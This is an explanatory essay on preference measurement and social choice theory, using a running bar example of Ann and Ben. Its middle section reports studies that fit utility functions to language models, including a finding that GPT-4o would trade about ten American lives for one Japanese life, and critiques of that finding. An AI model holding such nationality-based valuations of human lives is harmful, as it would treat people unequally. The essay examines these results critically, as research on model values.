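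Researchers could test the assumption by checking whether payments add up. If an annotator would pay $2 to go from a bad answer to a fair one and $3 to go from the fair one to a good one, she should pay $5 to go from the bad one to the good one. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applies a test of this general kind to language models that estimate, from a written description, a person's preferences for flights, apartment rentals and hotel rooms. It finds that no single utility in dollars, minus the price, could produce all of a model's estimates. If the person's preferences do fit such a utility, at least some of the estimates must be wrong. Estimates that passed the test could still be wrong about the person.

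### Response times as a sign of strength

Measuring the strength of preferences through payments requires an extra question, but annotators' response times may reveal it without one. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses this to improve reward models. Raw times are hard to compare because some annotators read slowly and some answers are long, so the method groups comparisons, for example by annotator, and uses only the order of the times within each group.

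Suppose Ann takes 1.2 seconds to choose beer over nothing, 1.7 seconds to choose a soft drink over nothing, and 2.3 seconds to choose beer over a soft drink. The software ranks the differences in utility between the options in these three choices in this order, from largest to smallest, and adds an artificial item with a fixed value of 0 at the bottom. It then looks for utilities that make this ranking probable. Having 0 at the bottom pushes all three differences above zero, so each chosen drink gets a higher utility than the rejected option.

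The probability comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. A difference of size s comes first with probability e^s divided by the sum of these exponentials over all the items. The same rule then applies to the remaining items. If a group contains only one comparison, its probability is e^s/(e^s + 1), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers can therefore mix comparisons that have response times with others that don't.

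Ann's three times imply that the soft drink is more than halfway from nothing to beer. If nothing has a utility of 0 and beer has 10, the soft drink's utility is above 5, but the times don't show whether it is 6 or 9. Adding more drinks gives more differences to rank, which narrows the possible range. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, such rankings can determine utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. In effect, the software builds a difference order from Ann's response times instead of her direct answers.

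On artificial data, Kaufmann and colleagues' method needed only 61 to 83 per cent as many comparisons to match a standard Bradley–Terry model. The advantage disappeared when they shuffled the response times, so it came from the information in those times. But the times were simulated with formulas in which stronger preferences produce faster choices. In their experiments with language models, they used agreement between annotators, not response time, to indicate preference strength.

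Real response times may have the same weakness as choice noise. An annotator can spot a spelling mistake in a second but may need several minutes to find a dangerous dose. Grouping comparisons by length or difficulty would help only if the developers already know what makes the medical comparison slow. Asking for a payment at least directs the annotator's attention to what is at stake.

### Utilities fitted to a language model's own choices

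Researchers have also applied these methods to AI systems, to find out what the systems themselves seem to prefer. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes by answering "A" or "B". The pairs were drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The researchers asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, and fitted a utility function to the results.

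They used a relative of the Bradley–Terry model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and an amount of noise σ(x), and

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. A lead equal to the combined noise gives x an 84 per cent chance. Noise again supplies the unit, although here it can differ between outcomes.

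The utilities fitted to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, correctly predicted 92 per cent of choices not used in the fitting, compared with 50 per cent for utilities fitted to random answers. The largest models almost never preferred one outcome to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. The researchers also asked about lotteries, and in more capable models the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes. Utilities estimated from the noise in a model's choices need not have this property, so the finding is some evidence that the utilities of more capable models resemble an expected-utility function.

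The best-known results are exchange rates. For each good, such as lives saved in a particular country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where N is the quantity. They then worked out how much of one good had the same utility as a given amount of another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The exchange rate is a ratio of quantities between which the model is indifferent, like the number of soft drinks for which Ann would swap a beer. It is not a ratio of utilities, so the model need not assign a Japanese life ten times the utility of an American one. Suppose a is 1 for both countries, and b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, and so do ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. One American life has a utility of 0, so the ratio of the utilities of single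 lives is undefined. Adding 5 to every utility makes this ratio 7.3 to 5, or 1.46, but the exchange rate is still ten to one.

The exchange rate between the two goods can also depend on the quantities compared. If the value of a were 2 for the United States and 1 for Japan, with b as before, one Japanese life would match about 3.2 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives would match only about 32. Anyone who reports a single rate has to choose which quantities to compare or average over several.

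A large exchange rate can also come from a weak preference. When a is the same for both goods, the rate is e raised to the gap in b divided by a. The rate is ten to one when the gap is 2.3 and a is 1, and also when the gap is 0.23 and a is 0.1. If each outcome has a noise of 1, the model chooses one Japanese life over one American life about 95 per cent of the time in the first case and 56 per cent in the second. In the second case, it also chooses ten American lives over one American life only 56 per cent of the time. Because its choices hardly depend on the number of lives, it takes many more lives to offset even a slight preference for one country.

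### When the model may answer "no preference"

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the hierarchy of countries came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of the 11 countries in the exchange-rate study, in both orders. When the four possible answers each favoured one of the two countries, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. But when they added a neutral answer, it answered "No preference" for every pair.

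Khan and colleagues conclude that the model constructs its answers in response to the question's format, and that researchers should not read them as stable internal preferences. They acknowledge that they averaged ratings and did not recompute exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues had already observed that a model may deny ranking nationalities when asked directly, while its choices across many questions form a ranking. On their view, the neutral answer could be a polite denial learned in training.

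If GPT-4o had no leaning at all, its forced choices should have averaged out to equality across countries, and they didn't. But the leaning may be very weak, because it disappears when the model can decline to choose. A more informative test would offer one Japanese life against five American lives, with a neutral answer available. A model that really valued one Japanese life as much as ten American lives should still choose the Japanese life.

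The forced choices also hide the difference between indifference and incomplete preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that some models always answer "A" to certain questions, even when the options change places. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car. The researchers interpret this as expressing indifference, and show that counting such cases as 50–50 makes the fitted utilities more accurate. GPT-4o chose consistently when the sum rose to $10,000 or fell to $1,000, but a person with incomplete preferences might also respond to changes that large. To test for indifference, the researchers would have to add a small sum, as the bar's 50-cent promotion did for Ann, and see whether GPT-4o took $3,050 over the car.

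Even a stable preference in such questions may have little influence on what a model does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) fitted utilities to seven more recent models in the same way, and these predicted on average 94 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. They then told each model that it was competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation, and that if it won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which the model had earlier ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

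Work done for a high-ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8 per cent of comparisons against the same task without one. Perhaps the low-ranked outcomes were attractive enough, since most of them still involved saving lives. But Zhou and Ackerman also found that offering a high-ranked outcome produced no better work than offering no outcome at all. The models did write worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful, so they took some account of the consequences. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models more often named their highest-utility option when answering open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. But answering those questions still involves choosing between outcomes, whereas writing an essay does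 not. Utilities fitted to choices may therefore predict further choices well but be a poor guide to how hard a model will work for an outcome.

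## Why adding up welfare needs comparisons between people

Ben has joined Ann at the bar, and the assistant has to order one drink for them to share. Ben likes the soft drink best, and he is indifferent between a guaranteed beer and a 0.4 chance of a soft drink with nothing otherwise. If getting nothing has a utility of 0 for him and the soft drink has 10, beer has 4. The programmer has the assistant add up the two people's utilities for each drink and order the one with the higher total.

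| | Nothing | Beer | Soft drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Ben | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 0 | 14 | 16 |
| Total with Ann's numbers doubled | 0 | 24 | 22 |
| Total with 20 added to Ann's numbers | 20 | 34 | 36 |

The soft drink has the higher total, 16 to 14. But 0, 12 and 20 represent Ann's preferences just as well as 0, 6 and 10, and with those numbers beer has the higher total, 24 to 22. Ann's preferences haven't changed, so the ranking of the drinks depends on a unit that somebody picked for convenience.

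If we multiply Ann's numbers by a weight w, beer totals 10w + 4 and the soft drink totals 6w + 10, which are equal when w is 1.5. With beer instead of the soft drink, Ann gains 4 of her units and Ben loses 6 of his. Beer is therefore the better order only if one of Ann's units matters more than 1.5 times as much as one of Ben's, and we can't tell whether it does from their choices between gambles.

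If every option serves the same number of people, adding 20 to Ann's numbers raises every total by 20 and doesn't change the ranking. Ranking such options by total welfare therefore requires unit comparisons (claims that one person gains more from a change than another loses) but not level comparisons (claims that one person is better off than another).

A rule of helping whoever is worst off requires comparing people's levels of welfare, but not the sizes of their gains and losses. In the table, the worse-off person is Ann at 6 with the soft drink and Ben at 4 with beer, so the rule selects the soft drink. If we subtract 5 from Ann's numbers, she is at 1 with the soft drink, while the worse-off person with beer is still Ben at 4, so the rule selects beer. Changing the unit for both people together, or even cubing all the numbers, would not change the choice, because the order of their levels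 would stay the same.

### Arrow's theorem

Many economists came to think that comparisons of welfare between people had no scientific basis. Sen (*The Possibility of Social Choice*, 1999) traces this view to Lionel Robbins, who wrote in the 1930s that every mind is inscrutable to every other. Economists who agreed with him had only each person's ranking of the options to work with, roughly the information that voters give.

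The Marquis de Condorcet had found in 1785 that majority voting can rank options in a circle. Suppose one customer ranks beer first, then the soft drink, then cider. A second ranks the soft drink first, then cider, then beer, and a third ranks cider first, then beer, then the soft drink. Two of the three prefer beer to the soft drink, two prefer the soft drink to cider, and two prefer cider to beer.

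In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered every rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking, and asked for four properties:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a complete and transitive group ranking, however the individuals rank the options.
2. Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher.
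3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences the group always follows, whatever everyone else prefers.

With at least three options and a finite number of people, at least two, no rule has all four.

The proof is short for two people. Suppose Ann prefers beer to the soft drink, Ben prefers the soft drink to beer, and the rule ranks beer higher. By independence, it must rank beer higher whenever they disagree in this way, whatever they think of other drinks. Now let Ann rank the soft drink above cider, and let Ben rank the soft drink above both beer and cider. The group still ranks beer above the soft drink, and it ranks the soft drink above cider because Ann and Ben both do. By transitivity, it ranks beer above cider. We haven't said how Ben ranks beer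 against cider, so by independence the group must follow Ann on that pair whatever he thinks. Similar steps extend her power to every other pair, which makes her a dictator.

Declaring beer and the soft drink tied doesn't help. Beer would still rank above cider in the case where Ben likes beer least, so the group would follow Ann against Ben there, and the argument could start from that pair. With more people, Condorcet's pattern of rankings completes the proof. If two or more people can impose their shared preferences on everyone else, the pattern shows that some of them can do so without the others, and repeating this step leaves one person who can do so alone. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) accordingly restates the theorem as a claim about circles: any rule with the other properties violates transitivity for some set of rankings.

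Independence may be the easiest condition to give up. Suppose a rule awards 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. If Ann puts beer first, Ben puts the soft drink first, and both put cider last, beer and the soft drink get 3 points each. If Ben then moves cider above beer, beer drops to 2 points and the soft drink wins, though neither person has changed how they rank beer against the soft drink. This seems arbitrary, and it gives Ben a reason to exaggerate his liking for cider. But if Ben ranks a third drink between the soft drink and beer, that may be a sign that he cares a lot about the difference between them, and under independence the group can't use that information.

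### What each kind of comparison allows

Sen's response, published in 1970, gave the rule more information. Each person contributes a utility function instead of a ranking, and the rule turns these functions into a group ranking. Sen defined what the numbers mean by specifying which changes to them must leave the group ranking the same. For example, if Ann's units can't be compared with Ben's, doubling her numbers must never change the group ranking. This rules out ranking options by the sum of utilities, because doubling Ann's numbers can change which option has the larger sum.

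Sen proved that Ann's and Ben's answers about gambles aren't enough to escape Arrow's theorem, even though they contain more than a ranking. Ann's numbers also show the relative sizes of her steps between drinks, but comparing two steps takes at least three outcomes. Under independence, when the group compares beer with the soft drink, it can use only her utilities for those two. We can turn her 10 and 6 into 1 and 0, or into any other pair in the same order, by changing the zero and the unit. That leaves only her ranking of the two drinks, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

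d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that a common zero doesn't help either if it is itself arbitrary and the units remain separate. Shifting everyone's numbers by the same amount and then rescaling each person's separately has the effect of shifting each person by a different amount.

Comparisons between people do help. The table lists the rules that remain if they must also treat everyone alike, meaning that swapping two people's utilities never changes the ranking.

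| What the numbers let us compare | Changes that must not matter | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own options, by order only | Any increasing change, separate for each person | None |
| Each person's own gains as well | au + b, with separate a and b for each person | None |
| Levels between people | The same increasing change for everyone | Rank by the utility of one position, such as the worst-off or the median person |
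| Gains between people | au + b, with the same a but separate b | The sum |
| Levels and gains between people | au + b, with the same a and b | The average with an adjustment for inequality, including the sum and the worst-off rule |

Two drinks with equal totals show how comparing gains alone leads to the sum. Suppose one gives Ann 7 and Ben 9, and the other gives Ann 6 and Ben 10. Since zeros don't matter, we can subtract 6 from Ann's numbers and 9 from Ben's. The first drink then gives Ann 1 and Ben 0, and the second gives Ann 0 and Ben 1. These are the same numbers with the people swapped, so a rule that treats the two people alike must rank the drinks equally. If one drink had a higher total, we could lower one person's number until the totals matched. The lowered version would then tie with the other drink, and the Pareto condition would rank the original above both.

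If only welfare levels can be compared, Ann and Ben's rule can't weigh large gains against small ones. If it favors the worst-off person, it does so even when that person gains very little and everyone else loses a lot. D'Aspremont and Gevers found that, under some further conditions, the only alternative is always giving priority to the best off, so a very weak equity requirement is enough to select the worst-off rule. John Rawls had defended a similar priority for the worst off in political philosophy, though he compared resources such as income rather than utilities.

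A rule is limited even if it can compare both levels and gains in utility between people. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, gives the example of a rule that ranks 10 for each of two people as equal to 8 for one and 14 for the other. Halving or doubling all the numbers and then adding the same constant to each must not change the ranking, so 10 each must also be as good as 9 and 12, or 6 and 18. The rule can give weight to reducing inequality, but it can't give more weight as inequality grows. It also can't take account of whether both people are desperately poor or very rich, because adding the same constant to everyone's utility must not change the ranking.

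Nebel doubts that these limits follow from what we can measure. If all the numbers double, everyone's welfare may have doubled, or somebody may have halved the unit, which changes only the notation. Someone could reasonably think that doubling everyone's welfare makes an inequality worse, but Sen's conditions require the rule to ignore both changes, because the numbers are the same in either case. Nebel's argument seems right, so the table shows what a program can do with the numbers alone and doesn't settle which moral views make sense.

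*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns the framework into a procedure for engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources. They first decide what they can compare, then use a rule that needs no more than that. The paper's example is an electricity grid that can't accept all the power its customers' solar panels produce. If each unit of lost power harms every customer equally, the operator should minimise the total loss. If the operator can tell only who suffers most, it should make the largest loss as small as possible. If it can't compare customers at all, the paper suggests relaxing independence so that the ranking can also depend on one fixed benchmark, such as losing all one's power. The operator can then multiply the customers' gains over the benchmark instead of adding them. For Ann and Ben, with getting nothing as the benchmark, the soft drink scores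 6 × 10 = 60 and beer 10 × 4 = 40. Doubling Ann's numbers doubles both scores, so the soft drink still wins, but the programmer must choose a benchmark and justify multiplying.

The programmer may not need an exact weight. Sen points out that we can be sure Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if we can't compare everyone's utilities precisely. If the programmer is confident that one of Ann's units matters between 0.7 and 1.3 times as much as one of Ben's, the soft drink has the higher total throughout that range. The ranking would be uncertain only if the range included 1.5.

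### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

Harsanyi reached a weighted sum in 1955 by assuming something about how groups should treat risk. His aggregation theorem has three conditions:

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms of expected-utility theory.
2. The group's preferences over lotteries satisfy them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

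The group's utility for any outcome x must then be

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c,

where the weights w and the constant c are the same for every outcome. If the group also prefers whatever at least one person prefers and nobody opposes, we can choose weights that are all positive.

To see why, suppose the bar also offers peanuts, which are worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben, and a song on the jukebox, worth 1 to Ben and 0 to Ann. Let the group's utility be 0 for nothing, k for the peanuts and m for the song. Now compare two lotteries. One gives a 1/16 chance of the soft drink and otherwise nothing. The other gives a 6/16 chance of the peanuts and a 10/16 chance of the song. Both lotteries are worth 6/16 to Ann and 10/16 to Ben, so each of them is indifferent, and by the third condition the group is too. The group ranks lotteries by their average utility, so

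U(soft drink)/16 = 6k/16 + 10m/16,

and the soft drink's utility for the group is 6k + 10m. The same reasoning gives 10k + 4m for beer, so k and m are the weights on Ann and Ben. (The peanuts and the song make the proof easy, but the theorem holds without such convenient outcomes.)

Arrow's theorem doesn't contradict this result, because Harsanyi considers only one set of preferences at a time. He doesn't require a rule that covers every possible set, or independence across them. As a result, his theorem can't supply the weights. If k is more than 1.5 times m, the group prefers beer. If it is less, the group prefers the soft drink. Either preference satisfies all three conditions. If the programmer doubles Ann's numbers, halving her weight gives the same group ranking.

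*Measure of Morality* (2025) makes the weights equal by adding a requirement of impartiality, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives equal weights from conditions on how the group's ranking depends on the available options. But equal weights on Ann and Ben don't determine how to trade her welfare against his until somebody fixes the unit of each person's utilities, either by a convention or by finding a fact about their welfare that the units should match. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) quote Arrow's remark about utilities in an interview, "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add." They propose using a common unit, such as an extra dollar that raises everyone's utility by the same amount, but they also show that several common units may fit the same preferences and lead to different sums.

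Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that writers on AI alignment use the theorem to argue that the objective of a system serving many people must be a weighted sum of their utilities. A designer can't easily reject this conclusion if they want the system to satisfy the expected-utility axioms and never to choose an option that is worse for everyone than an alternative. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that the group's utility is still close to a weighted sum when the theorem's conditions only nearly hold. So the designer has to choose weights, and a designer whose program just adds up stored numbers has chosen them by accident.

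A designer who drops completeness can still end up adding utilities. When her friend is there, Ann needs two utility functions, one for enjoyment and one for company. According to *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), an earlier extension of Harsanyi's theorem then gives the group a set of utility functions, each a weighted sum of one function from each person. If everyone has a weight of 1, the soft drink beats beer by 16 to 14 with Ann's enjoyment function and by 19 to 11 with her company function, so the group can rank the drinks even though Ann can't. If Ann's weight rises to 2, beer wins by 24 to 22 with the first function but the soft drink wins by 28 to 18 with the second, so the group can't rank them either.

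### Diamond's objection

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the second condition, that groups should satisfy the expected-utility axioms. With a weight of 1.5 on Ann, both drinks total 19. A coin toss between them also averages 19, so the group must be indifferent between beer, the soft drink and the toss. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives both people a chance of getting their way. His objection is more compelling when two patients need the only dose of a medicine and have equal claims to it. A single person who finds two drinks equally good has no such reason to toss a coin, so the independence axiom may be right for individuals but wrong for groups.

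Harsanyi replied that people who decide for others should be at least as rational as people who decide for themselves. His defenders can add that a group that prefers the toss would never order anything. If the coin comes up for beer, the group faces a certain beer, which it ranks below a toss, so it should toss again. The economist Mark Machina answered this with a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her children gets a treat. The losing child asks for another toss, and she refuses because the child has already had a fair chance. Her choice depends on what might have happened as well as on what can still happen, much like the rule that protects people with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

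Others, including Broome, keep the axiom and describe the outcomes more fully. They treat beer after a fair toss and beer ordered outright as different outcomes, because only the second treats Ben unfairly. The unfairness may lower the value of ordering beer outright to below 19, and then the toss can be better without breaking any axiom. But anyone can defend any axiom by redescribing the outcomes, so the defender has to explain which differences count. Unfairness seems a good candidate, since people complain about it even when a fair procedure would have given the same result.

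The objection matters in practice when a system makes the same choice repeatedly. If the assistant weights the numbers in the first table equally, it orders the soft drink every evening, for an average total of 16. Many friends would take turns instead, even though that would lower the average to 15. The programmer could allow for this by asking Ann and Ben to compare whole weeks instead of adding up separate evenings.

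Fairness of results raises a different problem. Suppose one coin toss gives a treat to both Ann and Ben or to neither, and another gives a treat to exactly one of them. If each cares only about their own treat, both are indifferent between the tosses, so Harsanyi's third condition requires the group to be indifferent too. Someone who thinks the second toss is worse because it leaves one person without a treat while the other has one must reject that condition, even if they accept all of Harsanyi's assumptions about risk.

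### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes in applying it to machine learning. Suppose a football match is on the bar's television. Ann is 90 per cent sure that it will go to extra time, and Ben is 90 per cent sure that it won't. The assistant could toss a coin now to choose the drink, which would give Ann an average utility of 8 and Ben an average of 7. Or it could wait, and order beer if there is extra time and the soft drink if there isn't. The wait itself would lower each person's utility by 1 unit.

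Using their own probabilities, Ann expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 − 1 = 8.6 from waiting and Ben expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 − 1 = 8.4, so both would rather wait. But if the assistant thinks extra time is 50% likely, it calculates that waiting is worth 7 to Ann and 6 to Ben, which is worse for both than tossing the coin. It will therefore toss the coin whatever positive weights it uses, even though both want to wait.

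Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that this conflict is general. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) summarises his result as follows: if people differ in both their beliefs and their utilities, a group that always respects unanimity must have the same preferences as one of its members. One response is to require the group to respect unanimity in fewer cases. Ann and Ben agree about waiting only because they disagree about the match, and one of them is giving a 90 per cent chance to something that won't happen, so their agreement is weak evidence that waiting is a good idea. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* restricts the unanimity condition and gets back a weighted sum of people's utilities.

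*Servant of Many Masters* (2017), by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, keeps unanimity and lets the weights change instead. It considers an AI system that makes decisions over time for several people, and describes the plans that can't be changed to make one person better off without making another worse off, when each person judges by their own beliefs. Such a plan in effect multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to what the system observes, so over time it gives more weight to the people whose beliefs predicted the observations better.

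If Ann and Ben start with equal weights and the match goes to extra time, Ann's weight becomes 0.9 and Ben's 0.1. Beer then scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 and the soft drink scores 6.4, so the assistant orders beer. If there is no extra time, the weights are reversed, and the soft drink wins by 9.6 to 4.6. Ignoring the drawbacks of waiting, both of them wanted this arrangement. If they had held the same beliefs, both weights would have shrunk by the same factor and their ratio would have stayed fixed, as it does in Harsanyi's sum.

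The new weights also apply to later choices. After extra time, Ann has nine times Ben's weight, and the assistant will keep ordering beer until other events restore some of his influence. Critch and Russell compare this to settling a bet, which Ben would have accepted beforehand because he expected to win. But if he was confident only because somebody had misinformed him about the match, he could reasonably object to having less say in what they drink next week.

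## What it means to compare two people's welfare

The assistant should order the beer if one of Ann's units matters more than 1.5 times as much as one of Ben's, and the soft drink if it matters less. Families settle disputes like this without knowing anyone's utilities. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gives an example in *Remarks on interpersonal utility theory* (1992). A family is about to open a can of either clam chowder or tomato soup for the children's lunch. Adam loves clams and finds tomatoes repulsive. His sister Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and indifferent to chowder. The children agree to have the chowder.

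Jeffrey thinks the children are right that Adam's preference is stronger than Eve's. He adds that his readers are in no position to have an opinion, because they don't know the children. Adam might have claimed to loathe tomatoes just to frustrate his sister, and only people who know him can rule that out.

The children have made a unit comparison without deciding which of them is better off, and Eve may be having the worse week. But it isn't obvious what they have compared. They could have compared how intensely each of them would feel, how high the soup ranks for each child, or which child they would rather be at lunch.

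### Whether any observation could settle it

The economist William Stanley Jevons wrote in 1871 that there seemed to be no common denominator of feeling between minds, and Lionel Robbins developed this into an argument in the 1930s. We can find out whether Ann prefers beer to a soft drink by offering her both and watching which she takes. But we can't learn from her choices for herself whether her preference is stronger than Ben's, because multiplying all her utilities by ten wouldn't change any of those choices.

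Robbins illustrated the problem with a story about an official in India who explained utilitarianism to a Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that it couldn't be right, since he was ten times as capable of happiness as the untouchable over there. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he saw no scientific way to refute him. He concluded that treating people as equally capable of happiness is a value judgement. According to *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010), Robbins denied that comparisons of welfare between people had scientific content but still gave them an important role in economics.

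His argument sets such a high standard of evidence that, by the same standard, nobody could know that another person was in pain at all. Adam's parents have seen his face when tomatoes are served and what he leaves on his plate when his sister is out. They are assuming that similar signs go with similar feelings. We rely on the same assumption whenever we believe that other people feel anything, so even if it is untestable, as Robbins could say, that is not a special problem for comparing how strong feelings are. The Brahmin offered no evidence that the other man felt hunger or injury any less than he did.

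Calling the comparison a value judgement also conflates two questions that the programmer has to keep separate. Someone who thinks Ann deserves less consideration because she was rude to the waiter can still admit that she would gain more from the beer than Ben would lose. The size of her gain seems to be a different question from how much it should count, which is a question of value.

Some economists tried to avoid comparing people's welfare by counting a policy as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they did. Suppose Ben has little money and would pay only $1 more for the soft drink than for the beer, while Ann would pay $1.50 more for the beer. If they ordered beer and she gave Ben $1.25, both would be happier than with the soft drink, so the test favours beer. But if she keeps her money, we can call beer the better order only by assuming that her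 $1.50 represents a larger benefit than his $1. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, object that the test makes this comparison implicitly, through the implausible assumption that an extra dollar does everyone the same amount of good, however rich they are.

Greaves and Lederman take it as given that some comparisons between people are true. If Donald gives $5 to a charity that provides mosquito nets, he loses far less than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain. In a companion paper, they add that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and that the difference was greater than the benefit a child gets from an extra scoop of ice cream. If a theory of welfare can't make sense of claims like these, that seems a reason to doubt it.

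### Counting noticeable steps

A hedonist would say the children are comparing pleasures and displeasures. These depend on what happens in their brains, so there is something in each child to compare. The hedonist still needs a unit, and in 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice. He declared such increases "equateable" for all pleasures and all persons.

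Psychologists had already measured thresholds of this kind for physical quantities such as weight. They call a difference just noticeable if a person can pick out the larger quantity a fixed share of the time, typically 75 per cent. In 1956 Duncan Luce applied the idea to preferences. Nobody can taste the difference between coffee with no sugar and coffee with one grain, or between one grain and two. If indifference were transitive, a coffee drinker who was indifferent to each added grain would have to be indifferent between no sugar and a bowlful. Luce avoided this conclusion with a threshold *δ*, like the one considered for Ann's 50 cents, so that a person prefers *x* to *y* only if *u*(*x*) exceeds *u*(*y*) by more than *δ*.

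Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, point out that the threshold supplies a unit. If one utility function that fits Ann's choices puts two drinks between four and five thresholds apart, so does every other function that fits them with the same threshold. An economist who relies only on choices can therefore count the noticeable steps between the drinks without asking Ann about gambles or feelings, which is a direct reply to Robbins. Suppose the bar can mix drinks in any proportion, and a programmer finds four noticeable steps from the soft drink up to the beer for Ann, and three from the beer up to the soft drink for Ben. By this measure, Ann's preference is stronger.

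That alone isn't enough to decide what to order, as Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge. They add an axiom, Consistency, under which society prefers a change that affects only one person's consumption exactly when that person does. So if Ann can't tell two drinks apart and nobody else is affected, society has no preference between them either.

This modest-looking condition is enough to make society count steps. Let society have its own threshold, *δ*₀. Improving Ann's drink by exactly one of her thresholds takes her to the point where any further improvement would produce a preference. By Consistency, society must be at the same point, so its utility has risen by exactly *δ*₀. The same holds for Ben. Every step, whoever takes it, therefore adds the same amount to society's utility, and a series of steps adds up. Across allocations that differ by whole numbers of steps for each person, society's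 utility must be

*U*(*x*) = *c* + Σᵢ (*δ*₀/*δ*ᵢ) *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ).

A person with a smaller threshold gets a larger weight. In the example, ordering beer means a gain of four steps and a loss of three, so the assistant orders beer.

Yew-Kwang Ng had derived a similar rule in 1975 from a condition under which society may take something from a person as long as she doesn't notice. Under that condition, taking one cent from Ben and giving it to Ann is an improvement if she notices the gain and he doesn't notice the loss. Argenziano and Gilboa think this feels like deception, since losses too small to notice today may add up. Their own axiom applies only when everyone else's consumption stays exactly the same, so it doesn't imply that the transfer is an improvement.

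Counting steps fits several common judgements. A disabled driver may notice every hundred metres between the car park and the door, while another driver hardly notices the walk, so the disabled driver should get the nearer space. Someone who is starving notices ten cents' worth of bread, but someone who consumes $500 worth of goods a day probably wouldn't notice another dollar's worth, and this seems to be part of why people favour taxing the rich more heavily.

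The rule gives a less attractive answer when one of two people must get a good bottle of wine and the other a poor one. A connoisseur notices more steps between the wines than a beginner does, so the connoisseur gets the good bottle. Argenziano and Gilboa admit that this seems unfair, especially if the connoisseur learned to appreciate wine by being rich enough to drink it. They reply that the beginner could learn too. If a good bottle is worth five steps more than a poor one to the connoisseur and only one step more to the beginner, giving it to the beginner tonight loses four steps. But if drinking it would raise the beginner's difference to seven steps, giving the beginner the good bottle on each later evening gains two, which makes up the loss after two more evenings.

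This reply helps only people who can learn and have time to. An old man with no palate would still get the poor wine every evening, though he might not mind, because he hardly tastes the difference. The deeper worry is that noticing more differences may not mean gaining more. A painter who can tell forty shades of red apart need not enjoy red more than someone who sees ten, and a person in agony may be bad at noticing small changes in a pain that matters enormously. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* asks why we should expect steps of utility to be equal for everyone, when even the felt length of a minute varies with age, circumstances and neurochemistry.

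Thresholds also share a weakness with Bradley–Terry scores, because the band can change the unit of both. If the band doubles Ann's threshold but leaves Ben's the same, her four steps become two, and the assistant switches to the soft drink. Edgeworth's unit was a noticeable increment of pleasure, but choices reveal only noticeable differences in preference, and distraction can change how large a difference must be to be noticed even when the pleasures stay the same.

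### Being Ann or being Ben

John Harsanyi suggested in 1953 that people compare welfare by imagining themselves in other people's places. Would you rather be Ann, with Ann's tastes, drinking a beer, or Ben, with Ben's tastes, drinking a soft drink? The answer, which philosophers call an extended preference, compares the two people's levels of welfare. Gambles can then be used to compare units. Suppose the bartender has to choose the shared drink knowing that he has an even chance of becoming Ann or Ben. If he orders the beer, he treats Ann's gain as larger than Ben's loss. If he also accepts how each of them ranks gambles over their own drinks, his choice implies that one of Ann's units is worth more than 1.5 of Ben's.

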